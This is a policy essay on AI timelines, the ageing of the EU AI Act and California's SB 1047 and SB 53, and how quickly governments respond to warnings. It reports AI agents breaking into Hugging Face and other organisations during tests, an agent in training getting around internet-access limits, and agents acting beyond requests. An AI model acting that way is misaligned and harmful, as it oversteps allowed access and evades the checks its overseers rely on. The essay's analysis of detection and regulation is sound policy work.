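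Even a well-defined event may be hard to recognise. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see from a distance that they will have to walk through it, but may disagree about when they have entered it. Some people already think that today's models are AGI. If more come to agree, governments could face headlines announcing that AGI has arrived while employment and growth still look ordinary.

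### Have forecasters earned trust?

Sarma and colleagues report a study of 95 old predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, although the study had limited data. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI, so the best available test is how well forecasters have predicted nearer events.

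Many forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious. The Effective Altruism Forum post *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports a prediction from early this year that the longest METR time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Even if horizons then doubled only every seven months, the slower rate of 2019 to 2025, they would reach about 32 hours by December. Experts also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR's report persuaded some experts that self-improving AI was closer than they had thought.

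Other predicted dates have moved later. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2027 to about 2030. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. By June 2026 he was predicting his "country of geniuses" if scaling laws held for another year or two, which makes the early end of his range about a year later. His earlier forecast could still come true, but an adviser should record such changes instead of treating each new prediction as the first.

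*AI 2027* underestimated how much AI would speed up research, but greatly overestimated how much AI could do unaided. According to thezvi, Anthropic's rate of progress doubled several months earlier than the scenario predicted. But the scenario originally forecast that AI could by now complete tasks more than 100 times as long as Naam finds it can in real work.

The steady movement towards earlier dates also suggests that forecasters had been underestimating AI progress. Metaculus' median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. If forecasters could have predicted these revisions, they should have made them sooner. The next revision could still go either way, because they may by now have corrected the mistake or overcorrected.

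Sarma and colleagues are right to trust the general direction of these forecasts more than any particular year. One limitation of their review is that language models drafted most of it, although the researchers then checked and revised the text. The review also dated quickly. It described AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations by themselves, and a few months later AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

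### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks that the argument between short and long timelines is a mistake for most people, who should give substantial weight to both. He offers two reasons. Well-informed people still disagree, and nobody has good grounds for assuming that the others are the ones who are wrong. And many of these people are individually very uncertain. Kokotajlo, for example, is well known for expecting transformative AI soon, but the 80% range around his median of 2030 runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term:

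| Presidential term | Chance that AI reaches Kokotajlo's threshold |
|---|---|
| The current one | 28% |
| The next one | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away.

He warns governments not to respond to this uncertainty by choosing the most convenient date that experts consider possible. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't reasonably act as if it won't. He also warns them not to wait for the uncertainty to go away, because that may not happen until AI is already transforming the world. He wants governments to prepare more for an early date, but also to fund work that takes years to produce results.

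Long projects are less wasteful under short timelines than they seem. Suppose an agency needs five years to build a laboratory for testing AI models, and the laboratory would be worthless if transformative AI arrived first. Ord puts the chance of that at about one in five, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it keeps a little under half. Even an official who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast should build the laboratory if finishing it in time would make it worth well over twice its cost.

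Ord's advice doesn't depend on the exact percentages, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unreliable probabilities does little to weaken it. The advice requires only that an early date and a late one both be realistic, which few people in this debate would deny. One weakness in his appeal to expert disagreement is that forecasters read much of the same research and often know one another, so their errors may be similar, and even a range that covers all their views could be too narrow.

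Planning for a late date also means expecting the world to change in the meantime. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may be leading the field, and China may have built its own advanced chip industry in response to American export controls. Ord would therefore put less weight on policies designed around today's companies and politics. He also worries that people who name a single early year will lose credibility when it passes, which could leave governments less willing to listen later. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, Anton Leicht thinks progress could stall and then leap, and he cautions against complacency during the pauses.

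Ord draws on an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who argues that even "long" timelines have become very short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away and wanted to start preparing because preparation takes so long. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years. Now many who say they have long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

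This makes the dispute less important for some decisions. A power station, a pension reform or a new regulator will still be in place in 20 years, so a government should consider advanced AI when planning it, whichever side is right. But Toner's point is mainly about what AI will be able to do. An official can accept it and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the economy will take decades longer to change.

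### What more evidence could settle

Better tests could settle much of the disagreement about what today's models can do. Researchers can check whether improvements in coding carry over to unfamiliar problems and work that requires judgement. Sarma and colleagues think that models that cost $10 billion or more to train will be especially informative about whether developers can reach AGI by enlarging current systems or will need new methods. AI companies could also publish more about how much of their research AI does, which would help outsiders separate the effects of AI from those of higher spending.

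Some findings would favour one side much more than the other:

| Subject | Evidence for rapid, general change | Evidence for slower or narrower change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models improve at judgement as quickly as they do at coding | Coding scores rise while judgement barely improves |
| AI research | Progress keeps accelerating after growth in spending slows | The acceleration ends when growth in spending slows |
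| Use | Companies routinely let AI finish projects lasting weeks | Most use remains short, with people checking each step |
| Economy | Output per worker rises sharply in many industries | Gains stay concentrated in software and similar work |

The disagreement in the last row will probably take longest to resolve, because a few more years of modest economic effects would fit either side's forecast. People who expect rapid change argue that much more capable AI could help companies overcome the obstacles that slow AI adoption today. Data about present systems can't fully test that claim, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

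Nor can data determine which event should count as AGI, or how much present growth is worth giving up to reduce a future danger.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should make officials reconsider their plans. They suggest two that would undermine the assumption of a long timeline: AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying these to automatic responses, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable and it is hard to know beforehand which ones will matter. Officials watching for these two signs would also need access to AI companies' internal data, where the automation of research could appear long before it affected products or economic statistics.

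## Do laws written early go out of date?

Legislators who write a law before this evidence is available have to guess what AI will look like when the law takes effect. People who advise waiting expect those guesses to be wrong and hard to correct. Three early attempts are now old enough to check: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later.

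An AI law can age badly because a number in it becomes obsolete, or because it regulates the wrong thing. Both mistakes come from not knowing how AI will develop, so they support the case for waiting to legislate. A law can also fail because politicians change their minds or officials don't prepare for it, but these failures don't support waiting, because they could happen even if everyone had predicted the technology perfectly.

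### Uses or models?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, most AI systems did one job each, so the draft classified them by use. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the resulting tiers. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Chatbot providers mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and most other AI carries no special duties.

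ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. A general-purpose model doesn't fit a list of uses, because one customer may use it to write poems and another to screen job applicants, and its developer may not know about either. Legislators added a chapter on the models themselves. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that all providers must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. Most must also document their models and tell businesses that build on them what the models can and can't do, though some open-source models are exempt from part of this documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" get no such exemption and must also test the models for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

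The EU's AI Act is the best example of a law whose early draft regulated the wrong thing, though the draft was incomplete more than mistaken. It regulated AI by how it is used, which still matters because an employer can reject people unfairly with any kind of software. But if the EU had finished the law in 2022, it would have needed an amendment almost immediately.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), according to the text in AGORA, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks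 on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, which would be $10 million if the compute cost $100 million.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill was wrong to regulate models by size, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He said the bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

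So California's governor was asking for more attention to how AI is used shortly after the EU had found that regulating use alone wasn't enough. His complaint about use is weaker than his complaint about small models. Rules for hospitals and banks would do little about someone who asks a general chatbot for help with an attack, and they wouldn't have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a developer's test. His point about small models is sound in principle. But the models that alarmed officials most in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-funded developers, so a law aimed at expensive models would probably have covered them.

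### Why legislators counted computing power

Legislators wanted a measure that developers could use to learn early whether the law applied to them. Test results are available only after training, and the number of users only after release, but developers have to budget in advance for training compute, the total number of calculations used to build a model. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act relies on this planning. Providers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they have reached it.

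Bommasani and colleagues list two other advantages. Researchers have fairly well-established methods for calculating training compute, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check a developer's figure. Outside checks matter because a law can fail if each company decides for itself whether the law covers it.

But compute measures only the calculations used to train a model, and several developments have weakened its connection with what the model can do. Better algorithms get more ability from the same number of calculations. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Models such as OpenAI's o1 also do more of their calculation while answering a question, which a limit on training compute doesn't cover. Compute also never indicated how many people would use a model or what they would use it for.

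A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict and too lenient at the same time. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need only about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a law with a 10²⁵ threshold would no longer cover new models with the same ability. Meanwhile, as developers buy more and better chips, ordinary models well behind the best would start to cross the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models but also more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would cover more of both.

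A stronger model can use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier that year. If so, a law with a compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted GPT-5, the stronger model. The estimate doesn't show that GPT-5 fell below any existing threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They also want governments to be able to replace the measure, not just change the threshold, since a new threshold won't help if the measure no longer tracks danger.

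### Was SB 1047 out of date before the veto?

Dean Ball claimed in Hyperdimensional that SB 1047 would have written compute thresholds into law, and that they were outdated before Newsom vetoed the bill. The model o1, which later changed Ball's mind about the danger, appeared in preview the same month as the veto. Much of its ability came from a method that the thresholds didn't fully measure.

Ball is right that the bill was too rigid, but the 10²⁶ figure is the wrong example. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to issue new regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on which models the bill covered. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The figure would have been fixed only until the first of these regulations, though that deadline was still more than two years after the veto, which is a long time in AI.

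Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, points out that the agency could adjust the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would rise with inflation. A newly trained model had to exceed both to be covered. The agency could therefore have lowered the compute threshold to any level without covering a model as cheap as DeepSeek's.

The dollar threshold would also have become more lenient without any amendment. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million when legislators wrote the bill. If the price of computing then halved, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applied, and the adjustment for inflation would allow still more. Better algorithms would let developers do more with each operation, so they could have built increasingly capable models that the law didn't cover.

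### What California changed the second time

When California tried again in 2025, it kept the 10²⁶ threshold. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the compute a developer uses to modify a model after its first training run, such as for reinforcement learning. This helps with one of the ways training has changed, but it leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Ball supported SB 53, so what he would accept from a law had changed much more over the year than the threshold had.

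SB 53 replaced the training-cost test with a test of the developer's revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. The revenue test exempts small companies from most of the work, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators acknowledged this in the law, writing that such models might one day require further legislation.

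California dropped most of the provisions that would have let it control the release of a model. SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it requires neither a shutdown capability nor outside audits. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would have required audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered. Legislators removed both provisions to satisfy opponents, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

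The Department of Technology has to recommend new definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly because he thought adaptability was critical, yet he signed a successor whose compute threshold is harder to update.

SB 53 is flexible in a different way, because it leaves the choice of tests and safeguards to developers. They must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They can therefore adopt a better test without waiting for the Legislature, but they can also weaken a safeguard. A company could still comply after dropping a promise like Anthropic's old pledge to pause, as long as it explained the change. Rules of this kind stay current mainly because companies keep rewriting their frameworks, which they may not do in the public's interest.

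### A power that Europe was slow to use

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is lower than the one in California's laws, and the Act has more ways to correct it. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the whole Act.

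The Act also lets officials correct mistakes about individual models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as how many people use it and which tools it can operate. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's abilities don't justify the classification, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

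These powers can keep an early law from being stuck with an old number, but only if someone uses them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 still listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April, tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months and the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it. When the amended Act took effect on July 27, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

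One plausible explanation for the delay is that companies plan their compliance around the threshold, so frequent changes would make the law less predictable. Another is political disagreement. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, while cheaper training is a reason to lower it. A delegated act avoids a full legislative process, but it doesn't resolve that conflict.

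The old threshold does less damage than it would in California, because the Commission can reclassify individual models. But if dozens of companies contest their classification, officials will have to study dozens of models. The February note also gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission needs in order to find dangerous models below the threshold.

### A delay that AI did not cause

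The AI Act's best-known setback was a delay that had little to do with its compute threshold. According to the Council of the EU, rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that came into force six days before the first of those dates, moved them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

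Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons: technical standards were late, and some countries were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission was also late. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on May 19, 2026. That was only eleven weeks before companies were due to comply.

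Uncertainty about AI may explain part of this, since it is hard to write a standard for testing a technology that keeps changing. But a government doesn't need to predict AI to appoint a regulator. The duties stayed largely the same, so legislators apparently still thought they were regulating the right things. The rules based on uses, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. The chapter on general-purpose models was added later in the drafting and took effect on time.

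Even so, a delay can permanently change whom a law protects. High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have separate rules. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 and leaves it mostly unchanged could avoid duties that would apply if it launched the same software a month later.

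The clearest political reversal happened in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its reporting requirements. President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025, before anyone could learn much about how quickly the threshold would go out of date.

The table compares these failures and whether a later start would have prevented them.

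| What went wrong | Cause | Would waiting have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models | Legislators regulated the wrong thing | Yes, though they corrected it before passing the law |
| 10²⁵ operations no longer picks out only the most advanced models | The number became obsolete | Only for a while, because a newer number would age too |
| No agency could have lowered SB 1047's $100 million figure | Legislators fixed a number that was likely to age | Not by itself; the bill needed a way to change the figure |
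| Europe postponed its high-risk rules | Standards and authorities weren't ready | Only if officials had used the time to prepare |
| The United States dropped Biden's reporting rules | A new president opposed the order | No |

The missing chapter is the only problem that waiting would clearly have helped with. So the evidence that early AI laws go out of date is weaker than you would expect from the number of delays and reversals. But three laws are a small sample, SB 1047 never took effect, and most of the rules in the other two are less than two years old.

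### What has lasted so far

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They cover manipulative techniques, social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and in schools, with limited exceptions. Legislators used the Omnibus to add bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These apply from December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act's bans describe what someone does to a person, so they don't become obsolete when developers change how they build models. The additions show that an early list can miss a harm. Adding to the list took new legislation, but legislators didn't have to abandon the original bans.

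Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. A year later, on schedule, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In late August it sent requests for information to companies, including Chinese ones, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them about their safety and security measures. The requests didn't mean that any company had broken the law.

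Later proposals resemble these duties. In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators and coordination on safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had made much of this law a year earlier. California's two bills differ, but both would require developers to write down how they assess severe risks, publish most of it, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

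This shows that legislators can identify useful duties before they know what the next models will do, but it doesn't show that the duties work. A rule can last because nobody enforces it, or because companies have paid to comply and no longer object. The EU's review of the companies' replies will be better evidence, particularly if officials find a problem that a company would not otherwise have disclosed.

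### Writing a law that ages well

Duties last longer when legislators define them by the harm they want to prevent and leave the technical method to rules that are easier to change. A duty to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons can outlast any particular test. SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care would probably have aged well too, because courts could have compared a developer's conduct with the best practice of the time. But companies can't be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by having agencies issue guidance and revise it regularly.

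Numerical thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies need to pay attention, but they need exceptions in both directions. The AI Act is better suited to uncertainty than either Californian design because it combines a threshold with a power to add dangerous models and a right to contest inclusion. SB 53 cannot cover a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations without a new law.

A power to update should also have a deadline. The AI Act calls for updates "when necessary," which let the Commission postpone a decision on the 10²⁵ threshold even though almost everyone involved agreed that it was old. The Omnibus is stricter on another subject, requiring the Commission to adopt rules by August 2, 2027, on where existing product law can replace some of the high-risk duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). SB 1047 would have required yearly updates, but if the agency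 had missed the first one, the old number would have stayed in force. To make inaction visible without forcing unnecessary changes, a legislature could require the agency to either change the number by a fixed date or publish its reasons for keeping it.

How precise the definition has to be also depends on what the law does to the companies it covers. If SB 53 wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to write some extra documents. If the Gottheimer bill wrongly includes one, the government could delay a useful product for 60 days, and if it wrongly excludes a dangerous model, the NSA would not have to examine it. A bill that can delay releases therefore needs a more precise definition of "covered model" than a disclosure law does, and a faster way to correct it.

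## Does the evidence come in time, and do governments act on it?

A law can define dangerous models well and still fail if officials learn of a danger too late to act. Waiting for evidence is safe only if somebody can notice the danger and tell the government, officials can decide what to do, and a rule can take effect, all before the danger does serious harm. Suppose testers need three months to notice a new ability, Congress needs a year to pass a law, and the law takes effect 18 months later. The whole process takes 33 months, and noticing the ability immediately would shorten it only to 30.

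The events of 2026 are the best test of this so far. Several serious warnings about frontier models emerged during the year, and no catastrophe had followed by early December.

### From Mythos to the June order

The first warning came in April from a developer, Anthropic, which said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. On the same day, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety tests (New York Times reporting, summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*). They had probably started work on it before the warning. Five months later, their bill and dozens of other AI safety proposals had stalled.

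The White House took five to nine weeks to respond, depending on when in April the count starts. President Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order on May 21. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised order twelve days later. Mondaq calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office.

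The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* asks developers only for voluntary cooperation, but it gives federal agencies firm instructions. They had 30 days to strengthen the defences of government computer systems and set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Within 60 days, they had to create a classified test of models' cyber skills and design the voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

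Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", California Insider reports. That fairly describes what it requires from developers, but it overlooks the work on defences. The more serious weakness is that the order depends on money from Congress, and the agency responsible for much of the work has been shrinking. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects legislators to ask how staffing and budget cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have weakened its ability to detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks.

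### The summer's incidents

The agencies' deadline for the voluntary June scheme was August 1. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before then, in an attack that lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably behind the attack, and it told the public the next day. The scheme would have been little help, since it covers only models that are about to be released.

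Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of the largest commercial systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to other people, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

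Other incidents took longer to come out. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April, so the earliest break-in may not have become public for three to four months. By late September, Parekh writes, the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases where agents had done things nobody asked for.

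The companies took the quickest and most costly action. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported at the time. It announced a broader pause in late September, within days of an agent in training getting around limits on its internet access. Anthropic later postponed the initial training of its next model, as part of Amodei's campaign for a slower pace. A company can stop its own work in a day, faster than any legislature can act, but it can also resume whenever it decides the problem is solved.

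Congress did much less. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections. Lieu had not found enough support for his bill, and the chairman of the House committee responsible for most of this legislation expected no vote until the following year.

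### A voluntary accord with dates

On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary but does not rule out later regulation.

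The administration then backed this with some pressure. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 it met the companies and agreed on deadlines with them, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and to announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have held a board meeting on its compliance.

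The companies' promises to hire auditors by the end of the year are better than most because outsiders can check whether they were kept. But an auditor hired on December 31 would start work more than five months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking any law.

The table sets out how long each step took for the main warnings, counting official responses from the date the public was told.

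| Warning | Who raised it | Time until the public knew | Official response | General federal rule binding developers by December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos's cyber skills (April) | Anthropic | Anthropic announced them before a general release | Executive order after 5–9 weeks | None |
| Attack on Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days, or 8 days for OpenAI's role | Bill after 2 days, accord after 10 weeks | None |
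| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests (from April) | Anthropic | Up to 3–4 months | Accord after about 9 weeks | None |

The last two rows list the same response, so nobody can say how much either incident contributed to it. The word "general" in the last column matters because in June the administration did use export controls to force one Anthropic model off the market.

States have gone further in making rules binding. WilmerHale reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 replicate California's disclosure law, SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News. These laws will give officials in three large states information they would otherwise get only if companies volunteered it. But California passed the original in 2025, before any of the year's warnings, so the copies are weak evidence that governments can make new rules in response to new warnings.

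### What the election changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and take control in January. By December 1 they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

It is unclear how much of this was about AI. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local contests, and Wiblin ranks it fourth or fifth among the reasons for the backlash. Voters in more than 30 places also approved limits on data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of these measures were in Ohio and that many dealt with zoning or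 permits. A person can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills without having a view on frontier models.

Polls on AI itself are clearer. In September, 64% of Americans told AP and its polling partner that AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites a figure of 67%, with 2% saying too slowly, and says four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

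Legislators have since written much more detailed proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
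- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with supporters in both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE draft comes closest to dealing with what happened in July, because it covers models that are still inside the company. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt work. If Trump signed it at the end of March, the delayed measures would apply from the end of September 2028, 26 months after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

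### How tests fall behind

The table measures delay from the moment somebody notices a problem, so it misses any time during which a model was dangerous and nobody knew. Bova's short paper *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (2025) models that hidden delay using METR's time-horizon data. In the simulations, testers who carry on as usual with a limited budget detect new levels of risk substantially late.

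The reasoning is easier to follow in an earlier, longer paper, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), which puts danger on a single scale. AI systems move up the scale as they improve, and different tests cover different parts of it. Testers estimate how dangerous AI is by taking the highest level that any test has detected. This estimate can be too low, because tests may miss a dangerous ability, but the model assumes that it is never too high.

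Suppose officials want to know when AI passes a danger threshold. If their tests are equally sensitive throughout, the chance that nobody has noticed is e^(−k × d), where k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far AI has gone past the threshold. When k is 0.5, that chance is 61% at one unit past the threshold and 8% at five units. If the tests are four times as sensitive, with k at 2, the chance at one unit falls to 14%.

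In the paper's example, AI becomes one unit more dangerous in each period. The better tests detect that it has crossed the danger threshold half a period late on average, and the worse ones one and a half periods late. Detection gets much worse if testing thins out at higher levels of danger. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 starting one unit past the threshold, the worse tests have a 40% chance of never detecting the crossing within the range studied, compared with about 10% for the better ones. If officials set the threshold beyond the point where testing thins out, even the better tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, but it is realistic that testing would thin out this way, because testers have had the least practice with the most dangerous abilities.

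Faster progress lets AI get further past a threshold before testers notice. Suppose testers build a fixed number of tests each month, and AI starts to improve twice as fast. The same tests then have to cover twice as much new ability. Testers still notice that the threshold has been crossed after about the same number of months, but by then AI is twice as far past it. METR had a version of this problem in 2026, when the best models outgrew its hardest tasks faster than it could replace them.

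Bova recommends wider use of METR's curve-fitting method, which reduces the delay in his simulations. It probably helps because the curve also uses how often a model fails, so testers don't have to rely entirely on the hardest task the model has completed. But fitting the curve still requires some tasks near the level that worries officials.

Bova and colleagues also explain why a good test may not lead to action. Companies racing to release a product put less money into testing. Developers facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and use their remaining effort to justify doing so. They may report a risk only after adding safeguards, which makes a system look safe even if the safeguards are new and unproven.

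The model is less informative about the kind of surprise that happened in July. It measures what AI can do, and OpenAI already knew that its agents might be good at hacking, since it was testing them for that. The surprise was what the agents chose to attack, which even a perfect measurement of their skill would not have predicted.

It also leaves out false alarms, which are part of the case for waiting. In 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked AI-powered misinformation as the world's greatest short-term threat. Cato argues that such misinformation disrupted neither that year's American election nor the 2026 midterms. Cato generally opposes regulation, and misinformation can do harm without disrupting an election, but the example is fair. A government that had passed severe restrictions because of the 2024 warning would have a hard time justifying them now.

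### Did the warnings come early enough?

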